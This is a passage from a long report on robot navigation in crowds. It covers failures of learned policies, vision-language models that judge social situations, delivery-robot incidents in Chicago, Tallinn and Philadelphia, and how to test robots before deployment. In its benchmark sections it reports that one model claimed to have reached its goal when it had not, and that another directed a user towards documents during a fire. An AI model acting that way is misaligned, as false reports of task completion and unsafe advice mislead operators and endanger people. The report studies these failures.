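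The pedestrians followed programmed rules, and the experiment didn't combine higher density with changes in speed or grouping. Real people may shuffle, turn sideways or lean on one another when space runs out, so they usually behave differently in a denser crowd. The largest test crowd was only 1.3 times as dense as the largest training crowd. For a model trained on typical street recordings, with about 0.35 people per square metre, a crowd of 2.33 people per square metre would be nearly seven times as dense as its training data.

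### Which problems carry over to cameras

The unused-slot failure only affects policies that receive a list of people. A camera model such as ViNT always gets the same number of pixels, and all of them vary in training. Pixel values also stay within a fixed range however many people are in view, so the normaliser can't produce the same sudden jump. But a developer who adds a list of detected people to a camera model's input could introduce the problem.

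Diluted attention is more plausible in camera models, because many of them use Transformers, which rely on attention. The number of image patches stays fixed, but in a crowd many more of them show people, and these may compete for attention with the one patch that shows someone stepping into the robot's path. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Growing summed penalties could affect a foundation model only if its developers used reinforcement learning with a penalty for each nearby person. SocialNav's reward has no such penalty.

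A camera model that has learned only to wait for a clear path can also freeze, because freezing doesn't depend on the input format.

A robot that relies on cameras cannot see people hidden behind others, whereas Zhang and colleagues' robot received their exact positions. Fan, Cheng and colleagues, in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, warn that a robot in a crowd may also get lost because people block its view. If people 0.4 metres wide stand at random, the chance of a clear line of sight over d metres is about e^(−0.4ρd), where ρ is again the density. For a door sign 3 metres away, that is 89% at 0.1 people per square metre and 6% at 2.33. Blocked views would make it harder for models such as ViNT to match the current view to stored pictures, which they already have trouble doing.

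## Vision-language models that reason about people and routes

Robots moving among people can lack ordinary social knowledge as well as steering practice. If a man is standing on a ladder, a planner's map shows a narrow obstacle with free floor beside it, so the shortest path may run right past him. Most people would keep well clear in case he fell. Robot datasets probably contain few ladders, but internet text and pictures contain a great many, so a vision-language model trained on them might supply the rule to keep clear.

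Developers connect these models to robots in two main ways. In the first, a conventional planner proposes several collision-free paths, and the model picks or scores them. *G2-Nav* (Liao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant in which the model's judgements go into a cost map, a grid that assigns each patch of floor a penalty, and an ordinary planner looks for the route with the lowest total penalty. In the second, the model makes navigation decisions itself, such as "turn left" or "wait".

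### Choosing among a planner's paths

Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, built the first design for a four-legged Spot robot. Its camera and laser scanner locate people, and a prediction network forecasts their movements over the next 2.4 seconds. The planner adds these forecasts to its map of obstacles and searches for routes to the goal. A standard search returns only the shortest route, so the planner also creates detours by sending routes through scattered intermediate points. It merges similar routes, keeps three to six, and draws them, numbered, on the camera image. The vision-language model then describes each route in a sentence, picks one and gives a reason. A fast controller based on ORCA steers the robot.

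GPT-4o, a 2024 model, chose paths well but answered too slowly. The team therefore had it choose paths in 4,851 images from the SCAND dataset, then trained a smaller 2025 model, Qwen-2.5 7B, to reproduce its answers. Even the smaller model ran on a server, not on the robot.

Fang and colleagues gave each controller three runs in each of four staged scenes: the man on the ladder, two people talking as they walked, a photographer with a subject, and a queue at a vending machine. In each scene they marked out a "social zone", such as a 1.8-metre square at the ladder or the space between the people talking, and timed how long the robot spent inside it.

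| Controller | Ladder: time to goal | Ladder: time in zone | Talking pair: time to goal | Talking pair: time in zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues' method | 28.5 s | 0 s | 28.5 s | 0 s |
| VLM-Social-Nav | 32.2 s | 0.7 s | Not reached | 0 s |
| GSON | 30.4 s | 8.3 s | 38.3 s | 1.4 s |
| ViNT | 46.2 s | 12.3 s | 47.1 s | 1.4 s |
| G-MPC | 54.6 s | 8.4 s | 68.1 s | 2.6 s |
| AttnGraph-RL | 29.1 s | 5.7 s | Not reached | 0 s |

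VLM-Social-Nav and GSON also use vision-language models, VLM-Social-Nav to score the robot's next action and GSON to identify groups of people. The new method stayed out of the zones in all four scenes. ViNT, which was also trained on SCAND, often drove straight toward the goal.

The team didn't run the same planner and controller without the vision-language model, so how much of this success comes from the model is unclear. In a separate test on ten scenes, forecasting 2.4 seconds ahead was enough to reduce the share of the planner's routes that cut through a group from 39.2% to 8.9%. The planner had therefore removed most of these routes before the model received any options. But forecasts can't explain the ladder result, because the man on the ladder wasn't moving.

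The team also asked 54 people to choose among three or four paths drawn on SCAND images, and showed each image to a vision-language model 12 times. In most images, the model's two most frequent choices matched the most popular human choices. This is weak support, because two paths picked at random would include the most popular human choice half to two thirds of the time.

### Questions about crowded scenes

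*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether such models understand what people around a robot are doing. The benchmark, which is unrelated to the navigation model SocialNav, has 4,968 multiple-choice questions about 60 scenes from SCAND. Each scene lasts 2.5 seconds and shows 6.65 people on average. The models received the camera images and a view from above, with a number on each person.

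The questions fall into three groups. Spatial questions include whether person 2 is ahead of the robot or to its left. Motion questions are about whether someone ended up closer to the robot or whether their path crosses the robot's route. Social questions are about whether the robot and a person affect each other's movement, and whether one is avoiding, overtaking, following, yielding to or not considering the other.

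At least five people answered the questions for each scene, and they often disagreed. A model's score on a question is the share of people who gave the same answer as the model. If four out of five people said "ahead", a model that answered "ahead" scored 80%. The highest possible overall score is 74%, which a model would get by always giving the most common human answer.

| Source of answers | Spatial | Motion | Social | All |
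|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 71% | 73% | 76% | 74% |
| Simple rules | 57% | 62% | 71% | 64% |
| Average person | 56% | 59% | 62% | 60% |
| o4-mini (2025) | 54% | 59% | 66% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 (2024) | 55% | 46% | 63% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 51% | 52% | 55% | 54% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 56% | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video (2024) | 35% | 58% | 48% | 46% |

The rule-based baseline uses only estimated positions. It draws a line from the robot to its goal, and if a person's path crosses the line, it answers that the person affects the robot and that the robot should avoid them. The baseline beat every model on the social questions, although o4-mini did slightly better than the average person.

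The averages hide how the models did in the encounters that matter most, because in most cases the robot could ignore the person. A model could therefore get a respectable average without being able to tell when to yield. When asked what the robot was doing in relation to someone, o4-mini answered "not considering" 84% of the time, and only 2.7% of those answers were ones that no human had given. It rarely answered "yielding to", but when it did, no human had given that answer in 57% of cases.

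GPT-4o had the lowest social score of the five models, and Fang and colleagues used its choices as training data. The tasks differ, though, and choosing a sensible path may be easier than naming a relationship. Its errors also tended towards caution. It answered that the robot was "avoiding" someone in 54% of cases, and in about half of those cases no human agreed. A robot that acted on such answers would presumably make unnecessary detours more often than it hit people.

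Poor spatial judgement seems to worsen the models' answers to social questions. When Munje and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 the most common human answers about space and motion, its agreement on whether a person affected the robot rose from 64% to 78%, close to the maximum of 82%. Part of this gain is almost automatic, because one of the supplied answers states whether the person is in the way. When the team checked for this, they found smaller gains.

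In a preliminary test, models also had to choose the robot's next waypoint from several candidates. With no description of the scene, o4-mini picked the human operator's waypoint 36% of the time. This rose to 39% when the prompt included the model's own answers about the people and to 46% when it included the human answers. These figures suggest that a better description of the scene leads to a better choice of movement, though they only measure agreement with the operator, and another waypoint may have been just as good.

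### Maps, missing frames and a fire

In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave models six diagnostic tasks with different amounts of information. For tasks with several versions, the table shows the hardest one.

| Task | Information | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a path on a text map | Complete | 0% | 100% | 0% | 73% |
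| Draw a path on a map with unknown cells | Incomplete | 0% | 93% | 0% | 56% |
| Infer a turn from five video frames | Incomplete | 50% | 64% | 53% | 51% |
| Choose the missing video frame | Incomplete | 54% | 92% | 12% | 68% |
| Track which way a character faces | Safety-relevant | 53% | 100% | 42% | 100% |
| Choose a direction in a fire | Safety-relevant | 98% | 100% | 100% | 67% |

The study also tested Llama 3 8B, from 2024, on the text tasks, and eight open models from 2023 to 2025 on the video tasks. None scored higher than GPT-5.

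On the hardest map with unknown cells, the robot could reach its goal only by crossing at least one of them. The scoring accepted either a path that treated unknown cells as passable or an answer that no path existed because they weren't. GPT-5 failed in 7% of runs, and the failures the paper describes were diagonal moves, which the instructions had forbidden. A robot with any width can't move diagonally between two cells if obstacles fill the other two cells at that corner.

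GPT-5 was also inconsistent across its successful runs. On an easier map, it assumed in all 100 runs that unknown cells were impassable. On the harder map, it answered in only 27% of runs that no path existed, so it must have treated an unknown cell as passable in about 66%. Both answers are logically sound, but a developer would want the model to make the same assumption every time, because in a crowd an unknown cell might be the floor behind a tall man, where a child could be standing.

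Han, Seo and colleagues conclude, mainly from the fire task, that newer models are not always more reliable. In the simple version, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash both chose the exit every time. The harder prompt added that the user's important thesis materials were in the building. Gemini 2.0 Flash still chose the exit in all 100 runs, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the user towards the documents in 32 runs and, in one run, to a server room that the scenario had not mentioned.

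That result shows that an upgrade isn't always safe, but it isn't part of a general trend. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better than its predecessor on most of the other tasks, and GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on every task in the table. Munje and colleagues' results are also mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people less often overall than Gemini 2.0, but it also gave fewer answers that no human had chosen (9% compared with 15%).

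The map and text scores come from repeating the same prompt 100 times, so they measure how consistently a model handles one map or one fire, not how many different ones it could handle.

### Navigation results from a 2026 model

The published results from these two benchmarks include no models from after 2025, and a later study suggests that some of the weaknesses have shrunk. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot directly. The model received ordinary camera images and a written route, such as instructions to cross a bedroom and stop in the bathroom. It had no map or navigation training. It chose when to look, moved in steps of 25 centimetres or turns of 15 degrees, and decided when to stop.

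GPT-6 Astra stopped within three metres of the goal in 75.7% of runs with medium reasoning effort and 81.3% with the highest. On the same 100 routes, a system built around GPT-5 had succeeded in 34%, and two built around GPT-5.5 in 44% and 55%. The older systems had panoramic images but made their models follow set steps for planning and choosing actions, so the better model may not explain the whole gain. Even so, GPT-4o's trouble with simple maps is no longer a good guide to what the best models can do.

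GPT-6 Astra was still unreliable. It failed all six attempts on 8% of the routes, and some but not all attempts on another 30%. It followed plausible but wrong landmarks, made movements that brought it no closer to the destination, and reported that it had arrived when it hadn't. This last error resembles the visual navigation models' tendency to stop at the wrong door.

The test also gave the model more time than it would have in a crowd. The simulator didn't advance while the model looked around, and each run allowed 2,400 seconds for at most 500 movements, or 4.8 seconds per movement if the model used them all. Dai and colleagues measured how well the model followed directions through rooms and did not measure how it dealt with pedestrians.

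### Why broad knowledge may not become safe motion

Delay is the most obvious obstacle. Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, put the usual response time of these models at between hundreds of milliseconds and several seconds, while local control generally needs about ten updates a second. If a robot moving at 1 metre per second and a woman walking at 1.3 metres per second approach each other, the gap closes by 4.6 metres during a two-second response, and the robot needs about 20 control decisions in that time. An answer that was correct for the original scene may be out of date when it arrives.

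Smaller models run faster but can be less capable. *Deploying Foundation Models for Embodied Navigation*, published in September 2026, notes that models with more than 10 billion parameters are often too large for a robot's own computer, and that smaller ones usually perform far worse. Running the model on a server avoids this trade-off but makes the robot depend on a network connection, which may be poor when thousands of people are using their phones outside a stadium.

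*Weak metric judgement* matters because steering depends on distances. A model can correctly explain that people dislike robots cutting between them and still misjudge whether a gap is 60 centimetres wide or 90. When Fang and colleagues also asked a vision-language model to draw its own path, it often drew a straight line to the goal that ignored obstacles and people, even though it could choose sensibly among paths the planner had drawn. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that newer models would do better, but a three-metre margin, which is generous for stopping in a building, is useless for passing a pedestrian.

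A model may lack *local context* however much it has read. Internet text won't mention that one school's pupils leave by the side gate on Fridays. *Deploying Foundation Models* shows how developers might add such facts, though it tested household objects rather than crowds. Its researchers modelled how objects moved around their laboratory during the day and gave this information to a language model. The robot's success rate at finding the objects rose from 57.5% to 80% when they followed a routine. It also rose from 37.5% to 50% when they moved at random, so some of the improvement must have come from something other than knowing the routine.

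A model can also lose context during a journey, because it can take in only a limited amount of past information. Fang and colleagues' model receives only the current image, so if the end of a queue is out of view, it may send the robot through the middle. The *Deploying Foundation Models* paper tested adding a small network that selects which observations to keep. With Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a 2025 model, one version of the network raised average success on a set of simulated household tasks from 15.2% to 21.0%, and on the long tasks from 2% to 14%.

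*Answers that vary with wording* are harder to guard against. One extra sentence about a thesis changed where Gemini 2.5 Flash sent people in a fire. In SocialNav-SUB, each prompt normally included the model's earlier answers about the same scene. Leaving them out reduced GPT-4o's agreement on social questions from 47% to 35%, but hardly affected its agreement on spatial questions. A robot's prompts change constantly as its software inserts new positions and instructions, so a developer can't assume that behaviour tested with one prompt will be the same with the next.

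### Advising a fast controller

Supporters of the first design can reply that the model doesn't need quick reactions or accurate distances if it only advises a controller that has both. Cai and colleagues express this as an optimisation problem. In simplified form, the controller looks for the path with the lowest cost

C(path) = λ₁C_goal + λ₂C_social + λ₃C_model,

while keeping at least a distance d_min from everyone's forecast position. The weights λ set how much each part matters, and C_model is higher for paths that depart from the model's advice. The controller recalculates this many times a second with fresh sensor data and reuses the latest advice until more arrives.

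Suppose a path between a photographer and her subject has a penalty of 8 and a path behind her has a penalty of 10. If the model's advice adds 5 to the first, the robot goes behind her. Whatever the model's advice, the robot rejects a third path with a penalty of 7 because it passes too close to a bystander. Bad advice might spoil a photograph, but it shouldn't cause a collision as long as the sensors and forecasts are right.

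Fang and colleagues deal with delay in a similar way. By the time the model returns its choice, the robot has moved and the planner has generated new paths, so the software follows the new path most like the one the model selected. Their results support this approach but come from three runs per scene, with actors in planned positions and low to moderate crowding.

How the advice reaches the controller also matters. VLM-Social-Nav scores only the next movement, and in the walking scene it blocked a pedestrian by stopping and turning in front of him. When Fang and colleagues showed their own model only the first 1.2 metres of each path, its choices matched VLM-Social-Nav's in 33 of 37 cases. This suggests that their method did better largely because the model could compare whole paths, and less because of better social judgement.

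SocialNav-SUB indirectly supports using a dedicated tracker to supply positions and a vision-language model to interpret them. Simple rules using estimated positions did well, and a vision-language model did better once it had good spatial answers.

Results on real streets are less encouraging. In *Walk With Me* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model chooses a destination from a spoken-style request such as "I want to go for a walk", then repeatedly decides whether the robot should proceed or wait, while a smaller navigation policy steers. The robot completed 12 of 20 outdoor trials, 7 of 10 as a delivery robot and 5 of 10 as a guide for a blind person.

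The team then tested different combinations of vision-language model and steering policy on the delivery routes, with ten trials for each. Among three models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led to five successes each and Gemini 3 Flash to four, while the best open model led to six. Changing the steering policy made a somewhat larger difference, from two successes with GNM or ViNT to six with SocialNav. Ten trials are too few to rank the vision-language models, but the results don't suggest that a better-known model makes up for poor steering. The team didn't test the robot without a vision-language model, so the trials can't show how much the model's decisions to wait improved safety.

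Better advice from the model may not get a robot through a dense crowd. If the planner freezes because no path stays at least d_min from everyone, the model has no paths to choose from. It could recommend waiting or taking another street, which would often be sensible, but that advice may come too late for a robot already in the middle of the crowd.

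## Delivery robots among the public in 2026

Commercial delivery robots meet far more strangers than research robots do, and no experimenter chooses how those strangers behave. In 2026, several bad encounters made the news in Chicago, Philadelphia and Tallinn. The operators' published statements about these encounters don't mention a foundation model. People also supervised some of the robots remotely, so a failure in an unusual situation may have nothing to do with how well a learned model generalises.

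### Two broken bus shelters in Chicago

On 22 March, a Serve Robotics robot drove into the glass side of a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town. Security footage shows it rolling straight into the panel, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. Two days later, a Coco Robotics robot broke the glass of another shelter, in Old Town. Neither crash injured anyone.

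Both companies promised to pay for the repairs and began investigations. Serve told CBS News that such incidents are "extremely rare" (*Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*), and Coco said that none of its robots had hit a structure like this before. Neither company had explained the cause by 26 March, but Coco told Popular Science that its crash had nothing to do with geolocation, the robot's estimate of its position.

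Glass is a plausible cause of the two crashes, because cameras see through it and laser beams can pass through it. But a steering fault or a bad command from a remote operator could also have caused them. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, the robotics researcher Vijay Kumar says that developers can't foresee everything that might go wrong in an environment as unstructured as a street. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain these crashes.

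It is unclear whether software was steering both robots in the Chicago crashes. The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026), a partly AI-generated incident record, describes them as autonomous systems responsible for their own navigation. That description fits Serve's robots better than Coco's. Days before the crashes, WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026) reported that a human always monitors Coco's robots, while Serve's largely drive themselves. CBS News' earlier report, *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*, said Coco was collecting video to help create a model for autonomous navigation.

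Even with Serve's robots, a person may be at fault. In 2022, one drove through a police cordon in Los Angeles. According to Erem News' *تدخل بشري يدفع روبوت "ديليفري" لاقتحام منطقة محظورة*, the company said a remote operator had taken over at the junction, paused at the yellow tape, and driven on when a bystander lifted it.

### A dozen robots on one pavement

One Monday morning around the start of September, a runner filmed a cluster of at least a dozen Coco robots blocking the pavement on Chicago's North Clark Street (CBS News, *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral*, 2026).

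In ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), Coco said a "sidewalk deployment error" had made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station for the day. The company said it cleared them within minutes, corrected the routing and added safeguards.

If that account is right, the fault was in the software that dispatches the fleet. Every robot could have steered well and still ended up in the jam, so the event is not evidence that the model generalises poorly. A test with a single robot would miss this risk, because the robots blocked the pavement together.

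### A red light in Tallinn

The most serious of these events happened in Tallinn on Monday 26 October, after dark and during rush hour. A Starship Technologies robot delivering for Bolt drove onto a pedestrian crossing in front of a city bus. Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026) reports that the bus driver and other road users said the robot had ignored a red light. The driver braked hard, but the bus still hit the robot, and several standing passengers fell. The city's transport company said up to nine people were hurt. Its board member Andrei Novikov told ERR News (*Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*) that nobody on the bus had asked for an ambulance, although one passenger later complained about their health.

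Novikov also said that the robot had "fled". Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's head of operations, disputed this. He said that the robot had contacted a support team, who moved it to the kerb, and that it stayed there for about 10 minutes.

According to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, Aaviksoo blamed the dark, a lit billboard behind the traffic lights, and pedestrian and vehicle signals that lined up from the robot's position. He also said the robot's light sensor hadn't worked properly and that the lack of approaching vehicles may have contributed to the decision to cross. This doesn't explain why the robot didn't detect the bus.

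This is the 2026 event closest to a distribution shift, because Starship attributes it partly to an unusual combination of darkness, background light and viewing angle. But Aaviksoo said the company's robots had already passed this crossing successfully more than 4,000 times, so the place was familiar. Starship also cited a faulty sensor, and it hasn't said whether a learned model interprets the lights.

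The 4,000 earlier crossings are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. One failure in about 4,000 is a rate of 0.025%, but if only 400 of those crossings were after dark with the billboard lit, the rate in those conditions would be about 0.25%. Some crossings counted as successes may also have been failures, because a robot that crossed on red when no traffic was coming would have reached the other side without anyone noticing.

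*Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП* (2026) reports that Starship changed its delivery route to avoid the crossing while it investigated. The precaution is sensible, but it could improve the fleet's safety record even if the robots got no better at reading traffic lights.

### A pedestrian who won't let the robot pass

Hunt's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026) reports that 78-year-old Carolyn Marvin regularly stands in front of delivery robots in Philadelphia to protest against companies replacing human couriers. On 14 October, she stopped one on Filbert Street, and police arrested her for disorderly conduct after she repeatedly refused to move. Infobae's *Bloquear robots que hacen domicilios puede llevarte a la cárcel* (2026) reports that other residents have kicked, tipped over or blocked the robots, which Avride operates for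 Uber Eats.

None of these reports describes a fault in the robot. Marvin may block one for 10 or 15 minutes, "moving as it does", as HeadTopics' *The Arrested Woman Who Won't Let The Robots Pass* puts it. This breaks the usual assumption that people and robots make way for each other. Suppose a robot directly in front of someone moves y metres to one side, and the person responds by moving cy metres in the same direction. The sideways gap between them is then

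gap = (1 − c)y.

A cooperative person who steps an equal distance the other way has c = −1, so a half-metre move by the robot opens a one-metre gap. If the person ignores the robot, c = 0 and the gap is half a metre. If the person copies every move, c = 1 and the gap stays at zero however far the robot goes. The robot could then get past only by moving faster than the person can, which would be dangerous so close to a pedestrian.

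Training among simulated people who ignore the robot doesn't prepare it for protesters who try to block it, because the simulated people never close a gap in response to its movements. Santjoko and colleagues' method, which estimates whether people are ignoring the robot or reacting to it, might make matters worse. A protester reacts to the robot's every move, so the software could mistake her for someone making way and choose the less cautious policy.

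More data may help a robot recognise that someone is blocking it, and Han and colleagues' campus recordings include people who did so deliberately. But a robot that recognises a protester in its way still has to wait, take another street or call a remote operator. Suomela and colleagues didn't count interventions caused by harassment as failures, though a company running the robots would still have to pay for them.

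The law also required the robot to stop for Marvin. Pennsylvania classes delivery robots as pedestrians, but they must give way to human pedestrians and cyclists, as Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia* explains. A robot that reliably gives way will sometimes be delayed. A developer could make it harder to block by having it edge forward until people move, but it would then also edge towards a wheelchair user who has no room to turn. A camera may not show whether someone is unwilling or unable to move.

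### Why incident counts don't give a failure rate

The companies' statements include some impressive totals, but they don't say how often the driving software fails.

| Source of the figures | Amount of use | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Coco | More than 1 million miles of deliveries | One collision with "a structure like this" |
| Serve | Hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 | No "serious incident" |
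| Starship | 24 million km and 11 million deliveries | "Rare", with no total |
| Chicago petition | None given | More than 350 reports by 8 December 2025 |

Each company chose what to count. Coco's figure covers only one kind of collision. Serve made its claim in the statement about the broken shelter, so it presumably doesn't regard that crash as serious. The petition to pause Chicago's robot trial has the opposite bias, since people who dislike the robots are probably more likely to report an incident. The petition's total comes from Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025).

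Even a fair count would need several other figures to go with it. Let E be the number of encounters that could go wrong and f the share that the driving software mishandles. Let h be the share of those mistakes that people correct in time, and r the share of the remaining failures that somebody reports. The expected number of reported incidents is

N = E × f × (1 − h) × r.

Suppose two fleets each have 10,000 such encounters and every uncorrected failure is reported. The first fleet has no supervision and its software mishandles one encounter in 1,000, so it has 10 reported incidents. The second fleet's software fails 100 times as often, mishandling one encounter in 10, but remote staff correct 99% of its mistakes, so it also has 10 reported incidents.

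Distance is a rough measure of E, because a kilometre on a quiet street involves fewer encounters than a kilometre outside a stadium. In its statement, Coco didn't say how crowded its routes were over the million miles. A single collision also gives a very imprecise rate. If such collisions happen independently, one in a million miles is consistent at the 95% level with a true rate between one in about 180,000 miles and one in about 40 million.

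Remote interventions can hide many failures. At the rate that Suomela and colleagues measured for their zero-shot policy, a million miles would require almost 14 million interventions, but the public might hear about only one accident, such as a broken shelter. Nothing suggests that Coco's robots need this much help, but the company's mileage alone can't rule it out. Starship's robots do get less human attention than that. Aaviksoo told ERR News that the company can't constantly monitor several thousand robots, so staff connect when there is a safety reason or a specific incident.

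Passers-by also correct robots' mistakes. Josh Robertson, who started the Chicago petition, told CBS News that his family instinctively got out of the way when a robot came towards them. The company might record that delivery as uneventful, even if the robot would have hit them had they kept walking. A count of near misses would include such moments only if somebody defined how close is too close and checked the video.

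Official records can miss events too. Estonia's Transport Administration told ERR News that its accident system had no record of a delivery robot crash that killed or injured anyone, but warned that some crashes might have gone unreported. A casualty register would also omit crashes without injuries, such as one in Tallinn in April 2020, when a robot drove into the wheel of a turning bus and left only scratches, according to Rus.Postimees' *Невозможное возможно?*. Counting only people hit by robots would leave out everyone who fell on the bus in October, because the braking hurt them without the robot touching them.

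### What Chicago requires operators to report

Chicago's trial will end in May 2027 unless the City Council extends it. The city's business department told CBS News that the permit requires companies to report injuries involving their robots. The city's transport department told WBEZ Chicago that both departments also review monthly reports from Coco and Serve, but neither news report describes their contents. Robertson's petition calls on the city to publish its safety and accessibility findings.

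A duty to report injuries covers the most important harms but probably leaves out much of what residents complain about. It would cover the man who told CBS News that he had needed stitches near his eye after stumbling over a robot and hitting its flag. But the most common complaint in the petition was obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a pavement or crossing. Some of these robots may have frozen, while others may have lost their connection or been waiting for an operator. Residents can't tell which, and the difference matters a great deal for measuring generalisation.

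Washington, DC, requires much more detail under the District of Columbia Code's *Reporting requirements* (2023). Operators must report the number of deliveries each robot completes, the duration, distance and route of every delivery, and a heat map of the most used routes. They must also describe collisions and report theft and vandalism. With those records, a city could compare collisions per kilometre on busy and quiet streets. It would also need to know how often a person took over, and why, to separate the software's performance from that of its supervisors.

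## How to test for generalisation limits before deployment

Developers can look for a robot's failures before the public encounters them and they appear in incident reports. The tests start with the training data and end with supervised trips on the site. Early tests are cheap and safe enough to repeat thousands of times. Later tests involve real people, so each trial costs more, but developers learn more from it about how people react.

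Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry linen along a corridor 2.5 metres wide. The robot uses a visual navigation model trained on recordings with at most 0.5 people per square metre. At shift change, 30 people may crowd into the 6 metres of corridor outside the lifts, which is 2 people per square metre, four times the highest density in the recordings. These figures are invented, but such a mismatch is plausible.

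### Comparing the training data with the site

The first stage is an audit, which doesn't need a robot. The team counts people in the corridor at different hours and compares the counts with the training recordings. Averaging over a large area can hide a crowd. If only five people are in the other 14 metres, the corridor as a whole averages 0.7 people per square metre, which looks only slightly busier than the training data.

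The team should also weight each hour by how many people the robot will meet. Suppose the area outside the lifts averages 2 people per square metre during shift changes, which take up one hour a day, and 0.1 for the other 23 hours. Multiplying density by time gives 2 for the busy hour and 2.3 for the rest of the day. A robot that runs all day would therefore have nearly half its encounters with people in 4% of its working time.

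The comparison should cover more than crowd density. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) recommends describing the intended setting in enough detail for others to judge whether a result applies there. Its list covers culture, people's abilities, the shape and use of the space, the robot's task, and whether people are alone, in groups or talking. For a hospital, the description would include beds, drip stands, crutches and visitors who have never encountered the robot. The task matters because a robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor may reasonably be less polite than one carrying linen.

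An audit finds gaps in the training data, but it can't predict how the model will behave in the situations the data leaves out. A model trained without examples of wheelchairs may still avoid them because it avoids anything solid. The team may also miss a gap if the recordings have no label for walking aids, or if the developer of a pretrained model hasn't published all the training data. If the team can't tell whether the data covers a situation, it is safer to assume that it doesn't.

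### Holding out places and kinds of crowd

Holding out whole hospitals is a better test than the random clips developers often set aside. If a training clip and a test clip come from the same corridor on the same morning, the model can do well on the test clip because it was trained on the same walls and lighting. With recordings from four hospitals, developers could train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat this until each hospital has served as the test.

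The team can do the same with crowds, for example by training one version only on scenes below 0.3 people per square metre and testing it on scenes between 0.3 and 0.5. If its errors rise sharply over that small step, the full model will probably struggle at 2 people per square metre.

Good results in this test would be much weaker evidence, because performance can collapse suddenly. Zhang and colleagues' policy without a cap on its inputs worked well with 15 people but almost never with 21. Tests on recordings are also open-loop, meaning the model's actions don't affect what happens next. And if the team downloaded an already trained model, its training data may have included the public dataset used for the test, as SCAND was included for ViNT and NoMaD.

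### Measures that success rate leaves out

Before running the robot, the team has to decide what counts as a failure. A success rate shows how often the robot reached its goal, but not what happened on the way. NavBench-GS, for example, allows up to two collisions in a successful run.

An overall success rate can also hide poor performance in the conditions that matter most. If the robot succeeds on 955 of 960 quiet trips and 28 of 40 trips at shift change, its overall success rate is 98.3%, but it fails on 30% of the trips the hospital is worried about. Reporting results separately for each condition avoids this problem. Francis and colleagues also recommend reporting distributions as well as averages, since the robot's average distance from people can be safe even if it passes a few of them very closely.

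Several other measures are needed:

- *Collisions* should be counted separately for people, walls and other robots. The speed and the part of the body matter too, since a slow touch on a shoe is less serious than a blow to someone on crutches.
- *Near misses* need a definition before the trials start, such as coming within 0.2 metres of someone or within one second of a collision.
- *Interventions* each need a recorded reason, because the supervisor may have prevented a collision or only helped a lost robot.
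- *Freezing* shows up in the time spent stationary and in failure to get closer to the goal.
- *Intrusion* into people's paths includes making them slow down, stop or step aside. The team can compare how long people take to walk the corridor with and without the robot.
- *Participants' ratings* cover discomfort that sensors miss.

Time to collision assumes that the robot and the person keep their present speed and direction. If p is the person's position relative to the robot, v their relative velocity and R their combined radius, it is the smallest time t for which

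|p + vt| = R.

Suppose a nurse is 3 metres from a robot, measured from centre to centre, and walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second while it moves towards her at 0.5 metres per second. The gap closes at 2 metres per second, so with a combined radius of 0.55 metres they would collide in about 1.2 seconds. A patient walking beside the robot at the same speed, 10 centimetres away, has no predicted collision, though he may feel crowded. Distance and time to collision therefore reveal different problems.

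Intrusion can be a serious problem even if everyone is safe. If 30 people each lose four seconds to spare the robot a one-minute wait, the hospital loses two minutes of people's time to save one minute of the robot's.

The next table applies these measures to the hospital. The thresholds are examples that don't come from a standard, and the hospital would have to choose its own.

| Shift | Change to test | Main measures | Illustrative pass criterion |
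|---|---|---|---|
| Density | From 0.5 to 2 people per square metre | Collisions, freezing | No contact in 300 trips, stationary for less than 20% of the time |
| Speed | Staff running at 3 metres per second | Near misses | Time to collision stays above one second in 99% of trips |
| Groups | Three people abreast, or staff moving a bed | Intrusion, collisions | Never drives between a bed and its staff in 300 trips |
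| Wheelchairs and walking aids | One person in ten uses one | Intrusion, ratings | No user has to reverse, and 90% rate the robot at least "somewhat safe" |
| People who ignore the robot | Nobody makes way | Collisions, interventions | No contact in 300 trips |
| People who block the robot | One person copies its sideways moves | Freezing, interventions | Stops, keeps its distance and calls for help within one minute |

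The table sets no minimum distance for dense crowds because a fixed one would be impossible to meet. At 2 people per square metre, evenly spaced people stand about 0.7 metres apart, centre to centre. The combined radius of a person and the robot is 0.55 metres, which leaves a gap of about 15 centimetres between them, so every robot would fail a rule requiring half a metre. Francis and colleagues advise setting such parameters for the context and reporting them. In this corridor, a lower speed limit might replace the distance rule, or the hospital might decide to keep the robot out of the crowd.

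### Simulators and whether their crowds react

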